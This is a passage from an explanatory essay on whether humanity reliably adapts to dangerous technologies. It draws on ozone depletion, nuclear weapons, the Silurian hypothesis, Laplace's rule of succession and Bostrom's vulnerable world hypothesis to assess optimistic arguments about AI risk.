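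This is the best example of global adaptation. It helped that only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and that they could develop substitutes. The damage is also reversible, though slowly. A molecule of one common type, CFC-12, lasts about 100 years on average, so half of what is in the air today will still be there in

100 × ln 2 ≈ 69 years.

The ozone over Antarctica is projected to recover to its 1980 level in about 2066, according to the United Nations' 2022 assessment. In a 2009 NASA-led simulation of a world without the Montreal Protocol, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065, and the midday sun in a city such as Washington could burn skin in about five minutes. That would have been a disaster for health and farming, but it probably would not have ended humanity.

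Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, thought people had been very lucky. The industry could have chosen compounds based on bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine does. In his Nobel lecture, he said this would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it. Equally capable people would have had almost no time to respond.

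### Nuclear weapons

The harm nuclear weapons cause was obvious from their first use in war. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of that year. States responded by building more. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and is still about 12,000.

People did adapt to one danger of nuclear weapons, the fallout from testing. In 1954 an American test called Castle Bravo showered radioactive ash on Marshall Islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Researchers later found that American children's teeth contained radioactive strontium from nuclear tests. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. As with the Comet, the harm was visible and limited, and governments had years to act.

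In a nuclear war, people would have only minutes to react. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American missile-warning centre in Colorado showed a large Soviet attack. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board. After about six minutes, officers concluded that the attack was not real, because satellites and radar had detected no missiles. The screens had shown data from a training exercise that somebody had fed into the live warning system.

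After the first false alarm, the Air Force set up a separate centre for tests and exercises to prevent the same mistake, according to an October 1980 report to the US Senate. In June 1980, seven months after that alarm, a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused another. The Air Force had learned from the first failure, but the second had a different cause. Both times, people found the mistake before anyone launched a missile. If they had not, a president might have had less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch missiles that nobody could recall.

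Mueller thinks the world's success in avoiding nuclear war shows that relations between the great powers were fairly stable all along. He approvingly quotes a 2026 *New York Times* editorial as saying, "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." *On AI Doom* gives more of the credit to decades of diplomacy and argues that there were still a couple of very close calls. The 1979 alarm fits either view. The checks worked, which favours Mueller, but the system had raised a false alarm about the kind of attack it most needed to identify correctly. On either view, the danger isn't over, so nuclear weapons are not yet an example of successful adaptation.

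### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In July 1942, three years before the first nuclear test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might set off nuclear fusion in the atmosphere. About four-fifths of the air is nitrogen, and at a high enough temperature two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to make more nuclei fuse, the reaction would spread around the world.

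Hans Bethe, another physicist at the meeting, soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. Hot air loses energy as radiation, so the reaction can sustain itself only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation carries it away. They compared the two with a safety factor:

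safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a 1946 Los Alamos report, examined whether a nuclear explosion could start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air. It calculated a safety factor, the rate at which the air would lose energy divided by the rate at which the reaction would produce it. If the factor is greater than 1, the reaction dies out. Under assumptions that favoured ignition, the factor never fell below about 1.6. The report also identified another way for the air to lose energy, which widened the margin for any bomb that could realistically be built. It still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis.

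The scientists were right, and no one was harmed. But they had to get the answer right in advance, by calculation alone, because the first failure would have killed everyone and left nobody to learn from it.

Similar calculations have been wrong. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected it to explode with the force of about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it exploded with the force of 15 million. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord compares the two calculations and argues that such work was not reliable enough to risk humanity's future on.

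Because the danger turned out not to exist, nobody found out whether the United States would have given up the bomb in the middle of a war if the calculation had been less clearly reassuring.

### The conditions for adaptation

The table compares the four cases.

| Technology | In use from | Signs of danger | Response | Could people undo a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | workers' deaths in 1924; evidence of wider harm in the 1960s and 1970s | phased out between the 1970s and 2021 | partly: lead in the air fell quickly, but brain damage is largely permanent |
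| CFCs | about 1930 | a theory in 1974; the ozone hole in 1985 | treaty in 1987 | yes, over most of a century |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | obvious from the start | ban on atmospheric tests by three powers in 1963; about 12,000 warheads remain | no, in the case of a large war |
| Ignition of the atmosphere | never possible | a theory in 1942 | calculation before the first test | no |

People adapted best when a technology did visible harm early, while it was still easy to replace, as with the Comet airliner. With leaded petrol, by contrast, hundreds of millions of people had been breathing lead for decades by the time researchers could show what it was doing to children.

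Failures also need to be small enough to leave most people unharmed. The Comet crashes killed 56 people but left everyone else able to investigate. Adaptation also depends on how fast the harm arrives and how fast institutions can act. Governments took two years to agree a treaty after the discovery of the ozone hole, which is quick for diplomacy but too slow to respond to a missile attack. If people can reverse the damage, they can still adapt after noticing it late, as they did with CFCs.

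A large nuclear war would meet only one of these conditions, that its harm would be visible. When people can't learn by trial and error, they have to rely on foresight, and there is some evidence that they can. Besides the calculation about the atmosphere, *On AI Doom* describes how biologists in 1974 voluntarily paused experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and resumed them in 1975 after agreeing on safety rules. But the danger proved small or non-existent in both cases, so neither shows how well foresight works against a technology that really could kill everyone.

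### What earlier generations feared

The adaptation claim would be stronger if earlier generations had often had good reason to expect extinction and had been wrong each time, but there is little evidence that they did. At a public debate in 2023, LeCun cited Socrates' objections to writing, the Catholic Church's objections to the printing press, and a fear that train passengers would be unable to breathe at high speed. Socrates thought writing would weaken people's memories and the Church feared losing control of doctrine, but neither predicted the end of humanity.

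Kitson's example from the 1940s is closer. Newspapers warned that the first electronic computers might reduce people to "degenerate serfs", an outcome people would have survived.

Andreessen and Landau-Taylor are both sceptical of current fears about AI, but they disagree about the history. Andreessen includes electric lighting and cars among the technologies that people thought would destroy the world or society. Landau-Taylor, writing in Palladium, finds no popular fear of that kind in the late nineteenth century, when trains and electric light were transforming cities. A few intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but the public took little interest. According to Landau-Taylor, widespread fear that technology would destroy civilisation began only after the First World War. If he is right, such predictions are only about a century old, and most of the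 supposed panics over earlier inventions were smaller worries.

Even then, most people feared the end of civilisation, which is a lesser disaster than extinction. Baldwin was talking about Europe, and Ehrlich about famine. *On AI Doom* looks for past cases in which experts seriously feared extinction for a long time, and finds only nuclear weapons. It excludes the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some of the public thought might create a black hole, because physicists were never seriously worried. It also excludes global warming, because most experts do not expect it to cause extinction.

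The list of technologies that could have ended humanity is similarly short. Nuclear weapons might belong on it, if the worst predictions of nuclear winter are right. So might biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly developed on a large scale after signing a treaty that banned them. It is hard to find many others before the present generation of AI. The relevant record has perhaps two cases, depending on how strict the definition is, and both are less than a century old and still ongoing. This is clearly not the long series of successes that the adaptation claim suggests.

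Landau-Taylor also accepts part of the opposing argument. He agrees with the thinkers of the 1920s that technology's power to destroy grows over time, and he thinks civilisation must be closer to destroying itself now than it was in 1918. He concludes that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, which is a more modest position than the claim that people always adapt. If he is right about the trend, people gained most of their experience of coping with technology when it could do much less damage.

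### Societies that did collapse

Many human societies have failed to adapt. Around 1200 BC, palaces across Greece burned and the Greeks lost the use of writing for about four centuries. The western Roman Empire broke up in the fifth century AD, and most of the great Maya cities of the southern lowlands were empty by the end of the tenth.

Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, examines several thousand years of such collapses in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He uses "Goliaths" to mean societies that a small group dominates by force. In his account, they grow where rulers can seize stored food such as grain, control the best weapons, and govern people who have nowhere else to go. They become fragile as the rich take more and more, rivals at the top fight one another, and ordinary people lose the will to defend the system. A drought or an invasion may then be enough to make them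 collapse.

Kemp also worked on a 2023 study, led by the ecologist Marten Scheffer, that analysed how long states last using methods from medical research on patient survival. One of its datasets covers 324 pre-modern states. The study estimated the chance that a state of a given age would soon end. This chance rose for roughly the first 200 years and then levelled off. A state that had lasted 150 years was therefore in more danger than a new one, so a long record of survival was not a sign of growing safety.

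The end of a state often meant conquest or a change of rulers rather than the death of its people. Several million people still speak Mayan languages, for example. Kemp argues that many people were better off afterwards, since they no longer paid taxes to the old rulers. Skeletons show that people in Europe grew taller after the fall of Rome.

Technology was rarely the main cause of a society's collapse. One of the better candidates for an exception is irrigation in southern Mesopotamia, where evaporating water left salt in the soil. In 1958 Thorkild Jacobsen and Robert Adams estimated from temple records that barley harvests fell from about 2,500 litres per hectare in 2400 BC to about 900 in 1700 BC, though later scholars have questioned how much of the decline was due to salt. A 2024 study of ancient DNA found no sign of a population crash on Easter Island before Europeans arrived, although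 the island was long the standard example of a people who ruined themselves by cutting down their trees.

Technology did more damage to people when others had it. Spanish ships, steel and horses helped to destroy the Aztec and Inca states, although the diseases the ships carried killed far more people than the weapons did. Mexico's population may have fallen by 80% or more within a century. People in Spain might still have thought that humans had adapted very well to European seafaring.

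These collapses are therefore evidence against the claim that societies always cope, but only indirect evidence about dangerous inventions. They were also local. When the Maya cities emptied, people in China were unaffected, and many Maya moved elsewhere and kept farming. Kemp thinks a collapse today would be much worse, because states have nuclear weapons, their economies depend on one another, and few people in rich countries know how to grow their own food.

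## The argument from a possible lost civilisation

Every collapse that historians know about left somebody to describe it or something to dig up. The Greeks lost writing after about 1200 BC, but the Egyptians kept theirs, and archaeologists can still find the burnt Greek palaces. A species that industrialised 50 million years ago and then died out everywhere would have left no neighbours to describe it, and perhaps no ruins. If that happened, people today could truthfully say they know of no industrial civilisation that destroyed itself.

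Nobody seems to have developed this idea into a full argument against the adaptation claim, though informal remarks along these lines are easy to find. ZME Science, for example, comments that the Silurian hypothesis highlights how little anyone knows about the long-term survival of civilisations, including ours. The nearest thing to a published argument is *Fermi paradox of human past, and corresponding x-risks*, a post by Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival. Turchin argues that if earlier civilisations died out, extinction is more likely to be typical of civilisations. But he is writing about what might kill us, not replying to people who think we always adapt, so anyone who wants to test the argument against the adaptation claim has to reconstruct it.

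### The argument in steps

A reasonable reconstruction has four steps.

1. People who make the adaptation claim support it with cases they know about, from fire to nuclear weapons.
2. A civilisation that failed completely would keep no records, and after millions of years it might leave nothing that geologists would recognise.
3. People would therefore know of no such failure, whether there had been none or several.
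4. So a list with no complete failures on it cannot show that complete failures are rare.

Suppose two planets each have an industrial species that has survived every dangerous invention for 300 years. The first planet had no earlier industrial species, while the second had four, tens of millions of years apart, and each killed itself with something it had invented. If erosion has removed the traces, historians on both planets have the same list of successes and will feel equally safe, although those on the second planet have much less reason to and no way of knowing that.

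The argument gives no reason to think the next technology will kill us, and at most removes one reason for thinking it won't. The philosopher John Pollock called this kind of objection an undercutting defeater, meaning one that removes the support some evidence gives a conclusion without supporting the opposite conclusion. In his example, an object looks red, and then you learn that a red light is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its looking red is no longer good evidence that it is.

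The second step is the doubtful one, and how doubtful depends on how the civilisation lived and died. If it ruined its climate by burning coal, the carbon should show up in the rocks, though geologists might attribute it to volcanoes. A large enough nuclear war might leave plutonium-244. An engineered disease would leave neither trace, so a species that died that way would be harder to find. But its landfills would already be in the ground, and Zalasiewicz would say that we ought to have found them however the species died.

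Civilisations that failed early would be the hardest to find. Deep-sea mud builds up at 3 centimetres per 1,000 years, so fifty years of global industry would span only 0.15 centimetres of it, a sixth of what our 300 years will span, and would produce much less rubbish. This helps the argument a little, because a species wiped out soon after industrialising would be a clear case of failing to adapt, and we could easily miss it.

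### Two ways a failure can go unseen

However carefully people study their own past, they can never find a case in which a technology killed everyone, because no human would be left to find it. This is an observation selection effect.

The extinction of an earlier species is different, because humans could still have evolved and found its remains. Only erosion, burial and our failure to recognise the traces could prevent us from detecting the species, and better geology can help with at least the last two. The exception is a disaster that also killed the ancestors of mammals, because humans would then not have evolved.

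A very similar kind of concealment misled Thomas Jefferson. In *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785), he listed the mammoth among America's living animals, although nobody had shown him a live one. He argued that "no instance can be produced" of nature letting a kind of animal die out. Like people who make the adaptation claim, he was reasoning from an unbroken record of survival. But the remains of extinct animals were in the ground, and people had already dug some of them up without understanding what they were.

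From 1796 onwards, the French anatomist Georges Cuvier established that species can go extinct by showing that mammoth bones did not belong to any living elephant. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* starts from Cuvier's discovery and argues that intelligent beings can cause extinctions, since humans have. This argument has a considerable advantage over one based on a lost civilisation, because the extinct animals are known to have existed and nobody has found such a civilisation.

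Jefferson's mistake shows that a record can look perfect because the failures are buried. But mammoth bones were already turning up when Jefferson wrote, whereas geologists have found no comparable trace of a lost civilisation. Bones changed people's minds about extinction, and nobody before Cuvier could have shown that it was common just by pointing out that the ground might contain anything.

The Silurian hypothesis illustrates only the failures that erosion and burial can hide. Its use in arguments about human extinction is an analogy, which would no longer hold if geologists proved that no earlier species had ever industrialised. That proof would rule out a buried failure, but humans would still be unable to observe their own extinction. It would also do little to support the claim that people always adapt, because it would equally rule out earlier civilisations that had adapted.

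### "The claim is about humans, not reptiles"

An optimist can say that the adaptation claim is only about people, who have science, newspapers, courts and a habit of arguing with one another. An industrial species of dinosaur might have had none of these, so its failure would not be evidence about whether people will adapt.

This is a fair point, but it changes the argument for optimism. If people will survive because of their institutions, the optimist needs to show that those institutions can handle a technology that allows no second attempt. The list of past successes is evidence of this only if it includes such technologies. It includes perhaps two, and both still exist.

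It is still reasonable to give human cases more weight than any others. Cases from another civilisation would also matter, especially when there are few human cases and their outcomes are not yet known. But the Silurian hypothesis doesn't provide any such cases. It only raises the possibility that an earlier civilisation developed dangerous technology and left no record of what happened.

### "A possibility is not evidence"

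Suppose a shop has made a profit every year for a decade, and somebody warns the owner that an earlier shop in the same building may have gone bankrupt and shredded its accounts. The warning could be true, but the owner would want some reason to believe it before changing plans. The fossil evidence makes an earlier civilisation unlikely, and PBS's *What if Humans Are Not Earth's First Civilization?* calls us "almost certainly the first".

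A defender of the argument can reply that it doesn't depend on an earlier civilisation having existed, because the list of successes would be the same either way. That is true, but the possibility of missing failures matters only in proportion to how likely it is that there were earlier civilisations. If there were almost certainly none, then there were almost certainly no hidden failures among them, and the planet with four dead predecessors is only an imagined case.

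The argument applies only to failures that would destroy their own evidence or whose evidence would disappear over time. It therefore doesn't allow anyone to dismiss any good record by inventing missing failures, as some people complain. When a lift falls, it leaves a wreck at the bottom of the shaft and there is usually an inquiry, so a long record of safe lifts is good evidence that lifts are safe. Human extinction is certainly a failure of the kind the argument covers, but Zalasiewicz disputes whether the ruin of an industrial species is.

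This objection largely succeeds against anyone who offers the Silurian hypothesis as evidence that civilisations fail, but it does not apply to someone who uses the hypothesis only to explain how a record can be misleading.

### "The hidden cases might be successes"

A lost civilisation need not have destroyed itself. An asteroid, an ice age or whatever ends most species within a few million years might have killed it, perhaps after it had managed its inventions very well for two million years. Schmidt and Frank's footprint paradox strengthens this objection, because a civilisation that learned to live cleanly would leave a fainter trace each year than a dirty one. Successful civilisations may therefore be at least as hard to detect in the rocks as failed ones.

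In 1620, Francis Bacon told the standard story about missing evidence. A man in a temple was looking at pictures of sailors who had prayed and survived shipwrecks when somebody asked whether he now accepted the power of the gods. He asked where the pictures were of those who had prayed and drowned. The reply works because everyone missing from the wall had drowned. If the missing sailors might equally well have been living safely in another port, the pictures would still be a poor sample, but nobody could say whether they made the sea look too safe or too dangerous.

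Lost civilisations may show that our list of past cases is incomplete, but they don't show that it is biased towards good outcomes. The gap that human extinction would leave can only bias the list in that direction.

Finding a lost civilisation would also not show, by itself, how likely civilisations are to survive. Any earlier industrial species must have died out or left Earth, because if it had flourished here ever since, it would still dominate the planet and humans would probably never have evolved. We could therefore find only species that had disappeared, however good civilisations are at surviving. Such a discovery would prove that an industrial species can end, which nobody doubts. It would be more useful to learn how long the species lasted and what killed it. Three hundred years of industry followed by a layer of nuclear fallout would be alarming, but three million years followed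 by an asteroid impact would be fairly encouraging.

### "Any ruin can be imagined"

Since there are no remains to check against, one can invent a civilisation that died of anything. A story about a species that wiped itself out with bombs is no more evidence that bombs are dangerous than a story about one that did so with telescopes is evidence that telescopes are. Schmidt and Frank were writing about explanations for rocks when they warned of "basically unfalsifiable" stories, but their warning applies just as well to lessons drawn for the present.

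Defenders of the argument should concede that it cannot identify which technology to worry about. Identifying one requires evidence about the technology itself, such as the Los Alamos physicists' calculations of whether a bomb could ignite the air.

Physical constraints can limit this speculation somewhat, though. A civilisation that uses energy has to get it from somewhere, and the waste has to go somewhere. In the same year as the Silurian paper, Frank and three other researchers tried to work out what follows from these constraints.

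### How a civilisation might end or endure

*The Anthropocene Generalized* (Frank, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2018) models a population and its planet with a set of simple equations. Consuming a resource lets the population grow faster, but it also pushes the planet away from the conditions in which the civilisation arose, which eventually harms the population. The first of three versions has a single resource. The second adds an alternative that does less damage, as solar power does compared with oil. The third also lets the planet keep changing by itself once it has been pushed far enough.

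The University of Rochester's *Alien apocalypse* describes four outcomes. In one, a die-off, the population overshoots, falls quickly and settles at a fraction of its peak. Frank compares this to losing seven out of ten people you know, and doubts that a complex civilisation could withstand it. In another, the sustainable outcome, the population notices the damage and switches to a cleaner resource in time, and both population and temperature level off. A civilisation that never switches may collapse.

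In the fourth outcome, the population switches but later collapses anyway, because the planet was already changing too much. Popular Science's *Could astrobiology research convince us to fight climate change?* reports that this result surprised Frank most, and that for a long time its graph looks like that of a civilisation that has found its balance.

This civilisation is a more useful example against the adaptation claim than a lost reptile one. During the calm period, its historians could truthfully write that their species had recognised a grave danger, acted on it and survived. Even with a complete record, they would be wrong to conclude that they were safe, because they would still be on their way to collapse.

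A later version of the model shows why the good years come first. Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"*, assumed that a civilisation gets its energy by burning things. If R₀ is its growth rate before industry, then technology raises the rate to

R₀ × (1 + (P − P₀) ÷ ΔP),

where P − P₀ is the carbon dioxide it has added to the air and ΔP is the amount that doubles the growth rate. Warming reduces the growth rate by

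R₀ × ((T − T₀) ÷ ΔT)²,

where T − T₀ is the warming so far and ΔT is how much the civilisation can tolerate. For Earth, they set ΔP at 30 parts per million and ΔT at 5°C.

The benefit rises in step with the carbon dioxide, but the harm rises with the square of the warming. One degree costs (1 ÷ 5)² = 4% of R₀, and five degrees cost 100% of it, or 25 times as much. The model also has a ceiling, N_max, on how many people the planet can feed, and growth slows to R₀ × (N_max − N) as the population N approaches it. If warming stopped at some level, a population near the ceiling would settle where this growth exactly balances the losses:

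N = N_max ÷ (1 + ((T − T₀) ÷ ΔT)²).

That gives 96% of the ceiling at 1°C of warming, 50% at 5°C and 20% at 10°C.

Savitch and colleagues started the model in 1820, with 1.29 billion people, and adjusted it to fit the growth in population and the rise in temperature since then. It fits both closely, so two centuries of nearly uninterrupted growth are compatible with a model in which climate change later cuts the growth short, though they are also compatible with models with better outcomes.

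The model cannot refute the adaptation claim, because its civilisation never responds to the warming. It keeps burning fuel, and the temperature can stop rising only when nobody is left. Savitch and colleagues say they left the response for later work, but the argument over whether humans will adapt is about that response. The 2018 version included a switch to a cleaner resource, and its result depended on how early the switch came and how sensitive the planet was.

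The four outcomes also don't show how often civilisations fail. Three of them are bad, but that doesn't make the chance of a bad end three in four, because the outcomes may not be equally likely. Their frequencies depend on which values the modellers choose, and nobody knows the right values for other civilisations.

The model was also partly inspired by Easter Island, where, according to the University of Rochester, the population fell from 10,000 to about 2,000 after the islanders used up their resources. But the 2024 ancient DNA study found no such crash before Europeans arrived. The model's equations also cover only the slow damage from using energy, so they have little to do with a weapon or disease that could kill most people within weeks.

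### The warnings of 2026

Frank told Paddison in 2026 that the questions behind the Silurian hypothesis were relevant to "exactly the moment that we're in", because people are pushing the planet into a new climate and doing nothing about it. He wondered whether humans are "an experiment that the planet has run, which is going to fail". Katharine Hayhoe, an atmospheric scientist at Texas Tech University who did not work on the 2018 paper, told Paddison that the thought experiment "exposes our potential vulnerability globally".

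Neither scientist claims that an earlier civilisation is evidence of this vulnerability. The evidence is the warming itself. The thought experiment seems to make it easier for both to picture industrial civilisation from outside, as something with a beginning and possibly an end. That may well be a good way to get people's attention, but it doesn't make the evidence any stronger.

### The plainer criticism of Andreessen and LeCun

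Critics of the adaptation claim usually don't appeal to a lost civilisation. *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises Andreessen's 2023 essay and LeCun's remarks in that year's public debate. It says both men use what it calls the argument from overestimation, which is that people usually overestimate the risks of new technologies, AI is a new technology, and so people are probably overestimating its risks.

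According to the essay, the examples behind this argument, such as writing, printing, trains and computers, all turned out to be safe. Airships are left off the list because the people who said they were too dangerous for mass transport were right. The list also leaves out some food additives that turned out to cause cancer and some pesticides that did severe harm. Without such cases, the examples show only that people overestimate the risks of technologies that turn out to be safe. Applying that to AI would require already knowing that AI will turn out to be safe.

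The reply that existing regulation will keep AI safe has some merit, according to the essay. A lender, for instance, may have to explain why it refused a loan, whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. But the essay expresses doubt that rules written for other purposes will cover behaviour nobody foresaw. It also states that a bad argument for the safety of AI is not an argument that AI is dangerous.

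This is a good criticism of people who say that warnings are usually wrong, but it works less well against people who say that we always adapt. They can accept airships as an example, since passengers switched to aeroplanes. Harmful pesticides also fit their view if governments eventually banned them. People noticed, survived and dealt with all of the essay's failures, so including them adds failures to the record but no extinctions.

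A critic of the claim that people always adapt has to discuss failures that nobody survives. *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, another LessWrong post, does this without imagining a lost reptile civilisation. It compares survival skills to an immune system. Infections are frequent and most are survivable, so animals with better defences outbreed the rest, and defences improve. Similarly, groups that prepare for pandemics suffer fewer of them, and others can copy what they do. Extinction leaves no survivors whose defences could improve. The post calls it an absorbing state, a term from probability theory for a state that can't be left once it is entered.

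A species can therefore become very good at handling frequent, moderate disasters without getting any practice with those that would wipe it out. This reasoning provides nearly everything the lost civilisation was supposed to add to the argument, and it doesn't depend on a species that hardly anyone believes existed. It doesn't establish whether any particular technology can cause extinction.

### Turchin on being first

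Turchin takes the possibility of earlier civilisations more literally than most. He puts the chance of one at less than 1%, and thinks we can be sure there was none in the last 10 million years, but argues that even a small chance deserves some caution. If an earlier civilisation died out, whatever killed it might still be around, and people could dig up a weapon, a virus or a hostile machine. He puts that risk at under 0.1%. He thinks such things are most likely to survive on the Moon, and notes that most become safer with age.

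Turchin also draws a warning from the opposite assumption, that we are the first. If ten civilisations arise on a typical planet, only one in ten is the first, so it would be a little surprising to find ourselves first. It would be less surprising if few or no others were going to follow us. He infers that if humans die out, the cause will probably also prevent another civilisation from evolving, such as runaway warming that kills most complex life. On this view, a pandemic or a nuclear war is a less likely end for us, because either would leave plenty of animals from which a new civilisation could evolve.

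Readers of the post objected that every planet with any civilisations has a first one, whose members will wonder why they are first, whatever happens afterwards. One reader imagined intelligent lungfish finding our remains 50 million years from now. The lungfish would conclude that civilisations appear about once every 50 million years, because they wouldn't know how long the Earth had gone without one before us.

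Turchin's two warnings are compatible, since one is about how likely extinction is and the other is about what form it would take. But if discovering a dead civilisation would raise our estimate of the chance that ours will die, then searching properly and finding none must lower it, at least slightly. The same applies to anyone who uses the Silurian hypothesis against the adaptation claim.

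## How much a record of survival can prove

If geologists found a civilisation that had killed itself, how far should that change our estimate of our own chances? The simplest way to get a number is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. If something has happened s times in n trials, and you know nothing else about it, the chance that it will happen on the next trial is

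(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

Laplace applied his rule of succession to the sunrise. From 5,000 years of recorded mornings he got odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day, but he added that anyone who understood the solar system would be far more confident.

Suppose people have faced ten dangerous technologies and survived them all. That record gives an estimated 1 in 12 chance, or about 8.3%, that the next one will kill everyone. The table shows how the estimate changes if we add a lost civilisation to the record.

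| Record | Calculation | Chance that the next technology is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Ten human survivals | 1 ÷ 12 | 8.3% |
| Ten human survivals, plus a civilisation that died of its first dangerous technology | 2 ÷ 13 | 15.4% |
| Ten human survivals, plus a 1% chance that such a civilisation existed | 0.99 × 8.33% + 0.01 × 15.38% | 8.4% |
| Ten human survivals, plus a civilisation that survived ten technologies and died of its eleventh | 2 ÷ 23 | 8.7% |
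| Ten human survivals, plus a civilisation that survived ten technologies and died in an asteroid impact | 1 ÷ 22 | 4.5% |

Proof that a species died of its first dangerous technology would nearly double the estimate. A 1% chance that this happened adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the fossil evidence suggests that even 1% is too high. The estimate would hardly change if the species had coped with ten dangerous technologies before one killed it, and it would fall by nearly half if the species had coped with ten and then been killed by an asteroid.

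Humanity's perfect record of survival also gives limited reassurance. Under Laplace's assumptions, people who have survived ten dangerous technologies have only about a 52% chance (11 ÷ 21) of surviving ten more.

### Why the rule is crude here

Laplace assumed that, before any trials, every death rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With no trials, his formula gives 1 ÷ 2, which implies that the people who lit the first fire should have put the chance of it killing everyone at 50%. After only ten survivals, the estimate still depends on that assumption. Another common starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to rates near 0% and near 100%, and its estimate from the same record is 4.5%.

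The count of ten is also arbitrary, because the formula doesn't define what counts as a separate technology. The propeller aircraft and the jet could be one or two. If only nuclear and biological weapons count, two survivals give 1 ÷ 4, or 25%. A list of a hundred inventions that hurt somebody gives about 1%, and a list of a thousand gives about 0.1%. An optimist and a pessimist can therefore each get the number they want by choosing what to count.

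A more basic problem is that Laplace's trials all carry the same risk, like drawing balls from an urn and putting each one back before the next draw. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also uses an urn in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where each ball stands for an invention. Most of the balls drawn so far are white, meaning beneficial, and some are shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People cannot put balls back into this urn, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

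What people could invent in 1700 depended on what they had already invented, so inventions do not arrive in random order. A printing press, for example, requires metalworking but not nuclear physics. If the most destructive inventions require advanced science, they will tend to come late, and a long run of safe early inventions is poor evidence about them. A harmful invention can also go on doing damage after it first appears. Laplace's formula counts nuclear weapons as a single trial, yet each year that they exist carries its own risk.

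A short run of safe draws is also weak evidence against a rare black ball. Suppose an urn holds 1,000 balls, and you think it equally likely that one is black or that none are. Ten draws would miss a single black ball 99% of the time, so ten safe draws should lower your confidence that the urn contains one only from 50% to 49.7%. If there is a black ball, people who keep drawing until the urn is empty will draw it.

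### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. This means that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone abhors, and the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems. Most people and governments follow their own interests, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation here means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that global output falls by more than half for over a decade, so a world could be vulnerable in this sense without facing extinction.

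The main example, from Bostrom, is an alternative history of nuclear physics. In 1933 Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard might have persuaded a few colleagues to keep quiet, but sooner or later any physics student could have worked out the method. Governments would have had to confiscate glass and batteries, and many cities would probably have been destroyed before they succeeded.

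Surviving nuclear weapons, which are hard to make, is weak evidence that people would have survived bombs that were easy to make. Cold War treaties and warning systems had to restrain only a small number of governments, and only nine states have the weapons now. The difficulty of making the bombs is a result of physics rather than human adaptation, so the nuclear record is a weaker example of successful adaptation than it may appear.

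Bostrom goes further and says of the missing black ball, "We have just been lucky." The record doesn't show that, because people needed little luck if the urn holds few or no black balls. He treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He suggests far more preventive policing and much stronger global government as remedies. These are controversial for reasons he partly accepts, since a surveillance system built to stop mass murder could end up serving a tyrant.

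### What ten survivals can rule out

Survival might still be evidence of safety even if Laplace's rule is the wrong way to measure it. A better approach is to compare possible extinction risks by calculating how likely our record of survival would be under each. If each technology has an independent chance r of killing everyone, the chance of surviving ten is (1 − r)¹⁰.

| Chance of death per technology | Chance of surviving ten | How many times likelier survival is at 1% |
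|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 90.4% | 1 |
| 5% | 59.9% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 34.9% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 926 |

Humanity is about 926 times more likely to survive ten dangerous technologies if each carries a 1% risk of extinction than if each carries a 50% risk. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally plausible should then be almost certain that 50% is wrong. But the same record hardly distinguishes 1% from 5%, and it only slightly favours 1% over 10%. Even a 1% risk per technology would give humanity about an even chance of dying out within 69 technologies.

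The physicist Adrian Kent made a similar point about particle colliders in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York might create strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Kent answered that the Moon's survival rules out a high probability of disaster but not a small one that would still matter. Under the most cautious assumptions in the physicists' argument, the Moon would have had about a 37% chance of surviving even if the collider had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe.

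### The anthropic shadow

These comparisons assume that survival counts as evidence at all. Some philosophers and scientists doubt this because of the observation selection effect. Anyone who looks at their own species' past will find that it survived, whether the true risk of extinction was 1% or 50%.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic shadow* that people who estimate the risk of natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, from past frequencies will systematically underestimate the disasters that leave no observers. The anthropic shadow is the range of past catastrophes that we could not find in our own history because they would have prevented our existence.

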